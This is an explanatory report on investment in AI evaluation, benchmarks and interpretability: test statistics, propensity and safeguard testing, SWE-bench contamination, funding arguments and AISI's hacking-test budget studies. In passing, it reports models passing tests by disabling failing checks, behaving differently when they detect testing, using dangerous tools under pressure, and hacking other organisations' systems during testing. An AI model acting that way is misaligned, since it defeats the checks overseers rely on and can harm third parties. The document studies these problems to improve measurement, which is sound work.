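# Investment in AI evaluation, benchmarks and interpretability tools

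## What evaluations, benchmarks and interpretability tools are

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Most evaluations today concern large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, given the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. A model's abilities emerge during training, often unpredictably, and are not programmed by hand. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates a model therefore has to find out by experiment what it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different people can give different models the same test. Interpretability is a separate line of research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Evaluations, benchmarks and interpretability are all forms of measurement,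 whereas capability research aims to make models able to do more.

Four groups fund or carry out AI evaluation. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models during development and publish some of the results at release. Governments run testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which examines leading systems before and after release. Outside evaluators test other organizations' models. Some, like METR, rely on donations, and others are businesses, like Artificial Analysis, which publishes *Coding Agent Benchmarks*. University researchers design benchmarks, work out the statistics and check other people's tests.

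### How a basic test works

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), describes the usual order of work in an evaluation. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the network.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model repairs faulty computer programs. They first write down the purpose of the test, since a buyer comparing two products and an official worried about cyberattacks need different tasks. They then define the skill and collect 400 faulty programs, each with automatic checks that only a correct repair should pass. The evaluator gives the model each program and a description of the fault, but not the checks. The test also needs a protocol, which sets the wording of the instructions (the prompt), the tools the model may use, and the limits on each attempt, including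 the token budget (the amount of text the model may process). The model runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot damage anything else.

Before the main test, the evaluator works on elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing power. Elicitation can affect the score more than the choice of model does, and an evaluator who does too little of it can underestimate what the model can do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming problems with an early scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results to it) and 28.3% with a better one.

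Elicitation can also push a score too high if the evaluator tunes the prompt on the same tasks used for the final score. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the tasks beforehand. In the invented case, the evaluator might use 4 programs for first experiments, 296 for tuning, and the last 100 only for the final score.

The model now makes four attempts at each of those 100 programs, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the checks score every attempt. Where no automatic check exists, as with an essay, human experts or a second language model grade the answer against written criteria, and the evaluator has to compare the second model's grades with human ones. Somebody also reads the logs, since models sometimes pass by disabling a failing check or finding a solution file that someone left in the sandbox. Suppose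 the model repairs 40 programs on every attempt, 20 on two attempts out of four, and 40 never. Its average success rate is 50%. If a program counts as solved when any of the four attempts works, the rate is 60%, and if all four must work, it is 40%. Which rate is relevant depends on how the model will be used. The 60% rate is closer to the situation of a hacker who can keep retrying, while the 40% rate is more useful to a company that needs dependable repairs.

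A rate from 100 programs also carries sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks and applies textbook statistics. With one attempt per task, the standard error of a success rate p over n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which for 50% over 100 tasks comes to 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here 9.8 points. With repeated attempts, the evaluator first averages the attempts on each task and then computes √(Var(s)/n), where s stands for those task averages. That gives a standard error of 4.5 points in the invented case, and an interval from about 41% to 59%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would narrow the interval to between 45% and 55%, but wrongly, because four attempts at one program are not independent of one another.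 Extra attempts buy a little precision; extra tasks buy much more.

The width of the interval depends on the question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. For these exact 100 programs, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency between attempts, which is roughly 2.5 points either way. People nearly always want to make a claim about program repair in general, and that requires the wider interval.

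A second model might score 60% on the same programs, with the same standard error. If the evaluator compares the two averages as though they came from unrelated tests, the ten-point gap has a margin of error of 12.5 points and could be due to chance. Comparing the models program by program is better, since both tend to do worse on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the margin falls to 8.8 points and the second model's lead is statistically significant. Miller recommends this paired comparison because it increases precision without further testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

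Statistics of this sort cannot establish validity, which is whether a test measures what people think it measures. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The connection between phenomenon and task can fail, as can the one between task and metric. For example, problems from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of skill at harder arithmetic. Only 53.4% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

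### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The repair test measures a capability, which is what a model can do when it tries. Many worries about AI are instead about propensity, which is what a model tends to do. For example, a model may be able to delete a company's files, but the company cares about whether it would. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities even though some failures come from propensities.

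Tests of capabilities and propensities need different mathematics. More skill at repairing programs never lowers a model's chance of success, so a capability test needs only one threshold per task, above which a model will probably succeed. But a model can fail by having too much or too little of a propensity such as risk aversion. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* therefore extends the standard formula from educational testing by giving each task a lower and an upper bound. A model should do well if its level of the propensity lies between them. Without the upper bound, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for capabilities.

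In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 28 propensities, from altruism to ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge. One language model wrote over 8,000 test items with intended bounds, and a second model estimated the bounds without seeing them. The estimates matched the intended bounds exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one step on a seven-step scale for 83.2%. This agreement is respectable for a first version, but it only checks the test items and does not yet measure any AI system.

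Propensities also vary with circumstances, which a single score doesn't capture. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them. Under standard conditions, OpenAI's o3 did so in 2.2% of cases and o4-mini in 7.8%, but under pressure the rate among models with such low rates rose as high as 59.3%. General capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can report the cases where the model mentions this, but it may notice without saying so.

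Safeguards are the protections that a developer adds to stop users from getting harmful help, and a safeguard test measures how well they resist attempts to get round them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A hacking test on Fable could return a low score because the safeguards blocked the requests, even if the model had the skill, so safeguards and skill need separate tests. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, asks developers for a version that does not refuse as well as the version that the public will use. Strict safeguards can also catch harmless requests. When Anthropic launched an earlier Fable in June 2026, it said that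 this sometimes happened and that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

The UK AI Security Institute also uses evaluations that are not automated. In red teaming, experts probe a model by hand for dangerous abilities or weak protections. Uplift studies compare people who have a model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute planned to start with automated tests that take a few days, then do manual work lasting up to several weeks where the early results looked worrying. It advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also says that such tests cannot meet every objective, but recommends them where time, expertise or money is short.

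### Testing from outside and explaining from inside

With every method so far, the evaluator supplies an input and records the model's output. Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer and try to work out which of them produced it. If the model in the invented case repairs a program, the behavioural test records a pass. Interpretability researchers would try to find out whether the model located the fault by reasoning about the code or recalled the repair from its training data, which matters greatly for how it will do on new programs. In principle, the same approach could reveal whether a model had recognised a test without mentioning it, which the written record would not show. How far present methods can do this is a separate question.

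Transcript analysis falls between evaluation and interpretability. Transcripts include the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They are easier to read than a model's internal computations and can show things that a score doesn't show. But they are still output, and may not fully describe those computations. Software for reading transcripts and software for studying internals might together be called understanding tools.

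### One benchmark, several uses

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, is a famous real counterpart to the invented repair test. It consists of problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 public software projects. A model receives the report and the old code, and its repair has to pass two sets of hidden tests, one to check that the fault is fixed and one to check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to warn of risk, because it counted the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key part of its "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. But many of the problems were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them and released 500 sound ones as SWE-bench Verified.

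The same tasks are useful for making models better at programming. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and a benchmark's scoring rule makes a convenient reward. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained a model on 1,700 tasks in the formats of SWE-bench and a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, using the same kinds of tests that SWE-bench uses for scoring to determine rewards. It checked that no task came from the benchmarks themselves. *EnvHarness* (2026) used SWE-bench problems directly, 100 for training and 407 others for the final test. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes it as an advantage that an environment designed for evaluation can also be used for training. These uses are legitimate as long as training and test problems are kept separate, but they mean that a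 team building a good test has often also built a useful environment for training.

Developers also use benchmark scores to market their models, and SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called Fable 5 state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks, then warned that its cybersecurity abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared it with its rivals on a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which Fable 5 scored 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 scored 58.6%. That gap could persuade a reader to buy the model or make them worry about it.

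These uses can make a benchmark less reliable. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, which is evidence that those tasks were in its training data. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set, which suggests that a model that had not seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. Near that level, a higher score may reflect exposure to the benchmark more than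 skill.

Any total for "spending on evaluation" depends on which costs are counted. The wages of the 93 developers who screened SWE-bench are an evaluation cost under almost any definition. It is less clear whether to count the computing bill when a company runs the same benchmark every week to choose between two ways of training its next model, or runs it once more for the launch announcement. A narrow definition would include only tests that look for risks, while a broad one would include every time someone scores a model. These definitions could produce very different totals from the same facts, so a figure for evaluation spending means little unless its author states what it includes.

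## The argument for spending far more on evaluation

Evaluators, government scientists and heads of AI companies have all called for more or better evaluation of AI systems, but they want different things, and hardly any of them names a sum of money.

### Who has asked for what

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) was one of the earlier calls for more spending on evaluation. Apollo, an outside evaluator, described its own field as more of an art than a science. It wanted research into the methods themselves, such as how much of the range of possible prompts a test covers, whether a rerun gives the same result, and whether results on today's systems predict anything about later ones. It asked public funders, including the US National Science Foundation, NIST and the AI safety institutes, to support this work with grants, and the big AI companies to contribute because they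 would benefit from better methods.

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) called for lasting organisations as well as research, along with shared testing tools and monitoring of AI systems after release. The group, which includes academics and staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft, criticised the building of fixed benchmarks that become obsolete within months. They also called for tests that reflect how people use the systems. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people and the system interact.

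*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* is a post by government scientists Keller, Steed and Bergman for the US government's AI testing centre, part of NIST. It lists open questions about whether tests measure what they claim to, how to interpret the results, and how to measure AI systems in real use. The questions include how well tests before release predict performance and harm afterwards, and which methods can separate a model's best or worst performance from its average. The post invites comments and mentions no budget. It is good evidence that basic problems are unsolved, but it doesn't indicate what solving them would cost.

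The best-known figure is for AI safety as a whole. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The money would cover nine areas of research. Three are kinds of evaluation: tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model tends to use them, and assessment of the resulting risk to society. A fourth area, interpretability, is also a form of measurement, though the paper lists it separately among the breakthroughs needed to make AI reliably safe. An equal division would give these four areas about 15% of their total AI research and development budgets, but the paper proposes no division. The paper also estimates that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety,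 but this figure covers all safety research and measures publications rather than spending.

In an early 2024 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Demis Hassabis*), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were no good enough evaluations for whether a system can deceive people or smuggle out its own code. He also wanted a lot more research on analysing what models represent internally. In 2025 he put a figure on the effort needed, saying that research to define and address the risks of AI probably needed "10 times more effort" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). The figure was rough and covered all research on AI risk, so it can't serve as an estimate for evaluation.

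Hassabis made his most detailed proposal in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory organisation. Companies would at first volunteer their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret from the companies. It would need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry.

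According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI also want outside testing before release. Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's testing centre and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* because the capacity to check AI systems is not keeping up with their capabilities. Esposito and Zhang (2026) overstate this agreement in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They write that industry leaders see evaluation as the main bottleneck, and cite the heads of Anthropic, NVIDIA, Databricks, IBM and Microsoft, but the statements they summarise are mostly about reliability, human feedback and monitoring, and do not amount to a call to fund evaluation.

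### Why better tests would matter

The case for spending far more has four premises. Decisions about releasing and regulating AI depend on tests. Present tests are not reliable enough for those decisions. More money and people would make them reliable, and the market will not supply enough of either.

Tests already influence decisions. Apollo Research points to responsible scaling policies, in which companies state what safeguards they will adopt once a model reaches a given level of capability. Weidinger and colleagues found that static benchmarks are used in release criteria, purchasing guidelines and policy debates. The standards body that Hassabis proposes would go further, because a model would eventually have to pass its tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

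But governments also act without good tests. Axios reported that fears about cyberattacks pushed US officials into improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This arguably strengthens the case for better tests, since officials will make such decisions anyway. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds the condition that somebody has to decide in advance what should follow from a result, because information that changes nobody's actions has no value.

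There is strong evidence that current tests are unreliable. Apollo Research cites an experiment in which small changes to the format of a prompt shifted some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That case is extreme, but Anthropic found shifts of about 5 points from changes as trivial as relabelling the options from (A) to (1). The prompting method can also change which model ranks higher. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when both used a new technique, but GPT-4 won when each model worked through every question 32 times and the majority answer counted.

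Bengio and colleagues also explain that tests for dangerous capabilities can show that a model has a capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because a slightly different setting or some extra training may bring it out. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about one developer's own test suite, describes a related limitation. The suite is meant to give a warning some time before a model becomes dangerous, and the speaker wanted more work on tests that would be informative at the point when drastic action is justified.

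How reliable a test has to be depends on its use. A shift of 5 points hardly matters to a researcher who wants to know whether models are improving quickly, but it matters a great deal if a law forbids releasing any model above a fixed score, because a company that could lose a lot of money could challenge the result in court.

### What money can and cannot fix

Some problems with evaluation are plainly problems of cost. Weidinger and colleagues cite HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University. Running it once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though Anthropic and Microsoft waived their charges, and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

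Statistical confidence also costs money. Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to say, for instance, that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. These would cost $30,000 at a hypothetical $1 per trial, or $3 million if each trial were a long task that cost $100 to run.

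More trials would not solve every problem, however. The 30,000 trials have to resemble normal use, which is hard to predict for a product that people can use for almost anything. They are a poor measure of the risk from malicious users, who deliberately search for failures. Bengio and colleagues also warn that advanced models may behave differently when someone is testing them. If so, repeating the same test a million times would give a precise but wrong estimate of how they behave in normal use. Solving these problems requires new ideas, so money helps only indirectly, by funding people to look for them.

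Money can also pay for secure testing environments. Taylor notes that, according to disclosures in summer 2026, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked into other organisations' systems during testing. More capable models will probably need stronger containment, which would make each test more expensive.

The form of the funding matters too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments and philanthropists treat continuous evaluation as critical infrastructure and stop relying on one-time grants. This makes sense because benchmarks go out of date. A grant that pays for a benchmark but not for its replacement may produce only a year or two of useful results.

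### The comparison with aircraft, medicines and cars

Supporters of more spending often point to older industries where testing became rigorous. In Apollo Research's account of aviation, the pioneers of the early twentieth century mainly wanted their aircraft to fly. Governments and industry began to agree on basic standards between about 1920 and 1950, and statistical analysis began to support those standards only after about 1960. By this timeline, aviation took about half a century to develop a mature system of testing, while AI developers release new models every few months.

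Drug developers test in stages to limit the risk to patients, but regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because trials can't find every problem. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of reported side effects helped to reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for the worst-affected group, males aged 12 to 17. If AI evaluation follows this pattern, much of the new money should go to monitoring AI systems already in use.

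Ideas about what to test in cars have changed. The industry first blamed drivers, which led to driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. When deaths kept rising, attention turned to "crashworthiness", meaning how well a car protects the people inside it. European regulators later extended this to protecting pedestrians and cyclists. A fixed set of tests from the early years would have missed most of these later concerns.

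Weidinger and colleagues also use the car industry as evidence of what testing institutions can achieve. They cite a 2015 report from the US road safety agency, which estimated that 613,501 lives were saved between 1960 and 2012. Testing was not the only cause. Better engineering and compulsory standards saved many of those lives, and Congress passed the law behind the agency only in 1966, six years into the period. The agency could also enforce its findings, and by the early 1980s its work had led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tires.

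AI also differs from these products in ways that make it harder to test. A car has a known purpose, whereas developers design generative AI for open-ended use, so it is harder to say what a test should measure. AI models, unlike aircraft wings, may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. The comparison gives good reason to think that sustained investment in testing is worthwhile when someone has the power to act on the results, but much less reason to think that AI testing could mature within the time available.

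### Why companies might not pay

The claim that the market will supply too little testing comes from economics. In the model that Esposito and Zhang propose, a benchmark question is useful only if its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models. They write the usefulness of one question as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. Adding up the weighted usefulness of all the questions gives B, which the paper calls validity, although it is closer to the benchmark's power to tell models apart. As models improve, c rises, the easy questions stop contributing and B falls. To restore it, someone has to write harder questions, and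 the people who can do so become scarcer and more expensive.

Now suppose that a benchmark is worth V(B) to society as a whole but its producer captures only a fraction α of that value. Society would want investment I to continue until the last dollar brings in a dollar's worth of benefit. The producer stops earlier, at the point where

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

with C(I) as the cost of the investment. To take an invented case, let the value grow with the square root of spending. A producer who captures half the value will then spend only a quarter of the ideal amount.

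This conclusion follows from the assumption that α is below 1. In practice, it matters how far below, and that probably varies by type of test. A programming benchmark has high private value because developers can use it to improve and advertise their models, and buyers will pay for comparisons. A test for deception has less private value because the public gains from an accurate result, while a bad result mainly costs the developer money. Even for programming, a company may prefer a benchmark that makes its models look good to one that is accurate.

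Esposito and Zhang support their claim that expert judgement is scarce with data on over a thousand professionals from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour. The data may well be sound, but micro1 has an interest in the conclusion.

Companies fund some safety evaluation without outside help. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted nine papers on safety evaluations by AI companies, compared with three on making AI honest and none on the safety of systems with several AI agents. It warned that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do anyway might waste money duplicating it. The market argument is therefore strongest for tests that companies have little reason to run or publish, and gives little support for subsidizing evaluation in general.

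### Objections and replies

Evaluation could also attract too much money. It is an unusually easy kind of safety research to start, since anyone can write a few dozen questions, run them on a public model and publish the scores. New funding might therefore produce many poor tests and draw researchers away from harder problems, such as making models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that people concerned about safety should stop pursuing pre-release evaluations and put more effort into expert oversight, AI governance and practical research that companies will use.

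The usual reply is that good evaluations are hard to produce, even if bad ones are easy, so funders should support fewer projects for longer. Apollo Research and Weidinger and colleagues ask for better methods and institutions, which more benchmarks alone would not provide. Expert overseers would also need reliable evidence about the systems they oversee. Crowding-out is less serious if the safety budget can grow, and Bengio and colleagues want a much larger total, which would leave room for both. The objection is a good one for a charity with a fixed budget, which has to choose between them.

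A more awkward problem is that good benchmarks help developers make models more capable, as when they train models on SWE-bench problems. Apollo Research itself credits academic benchmarks such as ImageNet, a test of image recognition, with advancing machine learning. A realistic hacking test could likewise work well for training a model to hack.

Keeping the tests secret would partly solve this problem. Hassabis wants the standards body to have tests that companies can't see, and Esposito and Zhang propose protected pools of questions with public rules for how the tests are made and run. This prevents developers from training directly on the questions, but it also makes the questions harder for outsiders to check. Even with secret tests, a developer who learns only that its model scored badly at long programming tasks still knows where to improve. Evaluation probably speeds up capability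 research somewhat, though the effect is likely smaller for tests of propensities and safeguards than for general tests of skill.

Passing a test can also give false assurance. If a model passes 20 safety tests, a minister or a customer may conclude that it is safe, even though the tests covered only a few situations. More spending could make this worse, because a large, official programme looks more convincing than a small one. Deception is especially troubling, because if a model can hide what it is doing, its other results become hard to trust. Hassabis described deception as a "root node" trait in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

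Manheim replies that people can go wrong by trusting evaluations or by ignoring them, and that even imperfect tests are better than making policy without evidence. This is right as long as the people who use the results understand their limits. Bengio and colleagues propose a more practical safeguard, with large safety margins while tests are weak and smaller ones as tests improve. Developers would carry the burden of proof by making a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. A passed test would be one piece of evidence among several and would not be enough to certify a system as safe.

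The most serious objection is that evaluators lack things that money can't buy directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that evaluations need a lot of time and resources, as well as data, logs and access to models, which developers hold and protect. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call this a "control gap". They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and test questions while outside institutions controlled the computers and the rules. In the African projects, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the resources needed to run it were at most partly independent.

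AI evaluation also lacks openness and legal authority. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed recommendations from 52 studies and found far more concern about how people report evaluations than about how they carry them out. Fuller reporting would cost developers fairly little, and legal authority would also cost little, at least compared with computing power. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require developers to let outside auditors examine a model's internals and train it further themselves, from the start of its development. Research grants can't secure that access if a developer refuses.

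Evaluators still need money, since even one with full legal access has to have staff and computers. This suggests that funding and authority have to grow together, and that the source of the funding matters. Adan and colleagues say evaluators control their resources only if the provider can't withdraw those resources at will, so they treat foundation grants more favourably than computing credits from companies. The same distinction applies to the standards body that Hassabis wants industry to fund. A compulsory fee would leave it free to publish bad results, because the companies it tests couldn't punish it by withholding money, as they could if contributions were voluntary.

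## What it costs to test a model's hacking ability reliably

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model exploits a weakness in a small simulated system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. In a cyber range, it carries out a long, multi-step attack across a simulated company network. Computers can score both. In 2026 AISI published several studies of how the results depend on the amount spent on each attempt, and some give a price, which evaluators seldom do.

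### Larger budgets, higher scores

Evaluators have to limit the length of each attempt, usually by capping tokens or turns (one turn is one action by the model). Until late 2025, the choice of cap made little difference in hacking tests. Models lost track of what they had tried or could not recover from an early mistake, so longer attempts mostly just cost more. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI ran some of its private tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran some of its own with a cap of 1,000 turns. Both caps were far larger than usual. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during long attempts the software replaced older parts of the record with a summary.

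Success rates kept rising as the budget grew, and they rose more for models from November 2025 than for older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The overall pattern was roughly logarithmic:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain from one doubling of the budget. Going from 10 to 50 million tokens is about 2.3 doublings. To get the same gain again, an evaluator would have to go to 250 million tokens, and then to 1.25 billion, so each equal step up in the score needs a budget five times larger than the last. (The pattern has to break down eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%.)

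AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could cross a danger threshold in a safety policy. It also acknowledges that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

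A larger study followed in June. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and the same cap of 50 million tokens. To judge whether a model's score had levelled off, they calculated its rate of improvement at the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

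where y is the success rate at a given budget. This gives the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the current trend continued. Below 1 point, they counted the score as level. All ten models were still above that line at 50 million tokens, so even these expensive results are lower bounds.

Newer models did better partly by solving harder tasks and partly by solving the same tasks more consistently. On the capture-the-flag tasks, they also used fewer tokens per success. So it gets cheaper over time to check whether a model can do a particular task, but not to find the hardest task it can do.

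The cyber ranges show the effect of the cap most clearly. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The evaluators allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, with a cost limit of about $80. McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on it, and three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one.

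According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed this range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that, with larger budgets, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had completed it. These networks are small and have no active defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model could attack a well-defended company.

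### Longer tasks need more tokens

The number of tokens a model needs depends on how long the task would take a person. AISI compared the two for 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task it took the cheapest successful attempt by any model, to reduce the effect of wasted effort. The results followed a power law:

tokens ≈ k · (human time)^β

with β between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If β is 1, a task that takes a person an hour needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. If β is 0.7, it needs about 18 times as many.

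AISI gives the illustration of a one-minute task taking thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. These figures rise faster than the formula allows even with β at 1, so they are only a loose guide. Token use varies a lot around the trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The data also exclude every task that no model has solved, and those tasks may need far more tokens than the trend suggests, or may be impossible for current models with any number of tokens.

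Still, the general relationship explains why a token cap distorts results mostly on the hardest tasks, which it is most likely to cut off. A budget of 2.5 million tokens may be plenty for a ten-minute task and far too little for a ten-hour one. A failure on a hard task could mean that the model lacked the skill or ran out of tokens, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The token budget has a large effect on time horizons, a popular measure of progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the time horizon of the best models on its hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

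The 14-hour figure is good evidence that the time horizon at the larger budget is much longer than 2 hours, but weak evidence that it is 14 hours rather than 10 or 20. In May, AISI said the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. It also said that without the 2.5 million cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. The later 14-hour estimate uses a statistical method designed for attempts that the budget cut short, but it probably still extrapolates beyond AISI's tasks.

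The token budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026, AISI used the small budget of 2.5 million tokens to estimate that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* puts these models' doubling times at 67 to 91 days with the small budget and 40 to 50 days with the large one.

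AISI deliberately kept the small budget for its long-running trend because a fixed cap makes old and new models comparable. That is reasonable for measuring a trend, but poor for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do. An evaluator who wants to know both has to pay for tests at more than one budget, as AISI now does.

### Where extra computing did not help

Long attempts may help more in hacking than in other skills. To compare, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks, with up to 100 tasks from each. Every model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the highest that evaluators typically use to the study's much larger one.

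| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
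| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains have different explanations. On the two software benchmarks, some evaluators already use large budgets, and most of the benefit comes before that point. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, a larger gain that mostly reflects the lower starting point. Extra computing more clearly failed to help on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens even though the study allowed more than 600 times as many.

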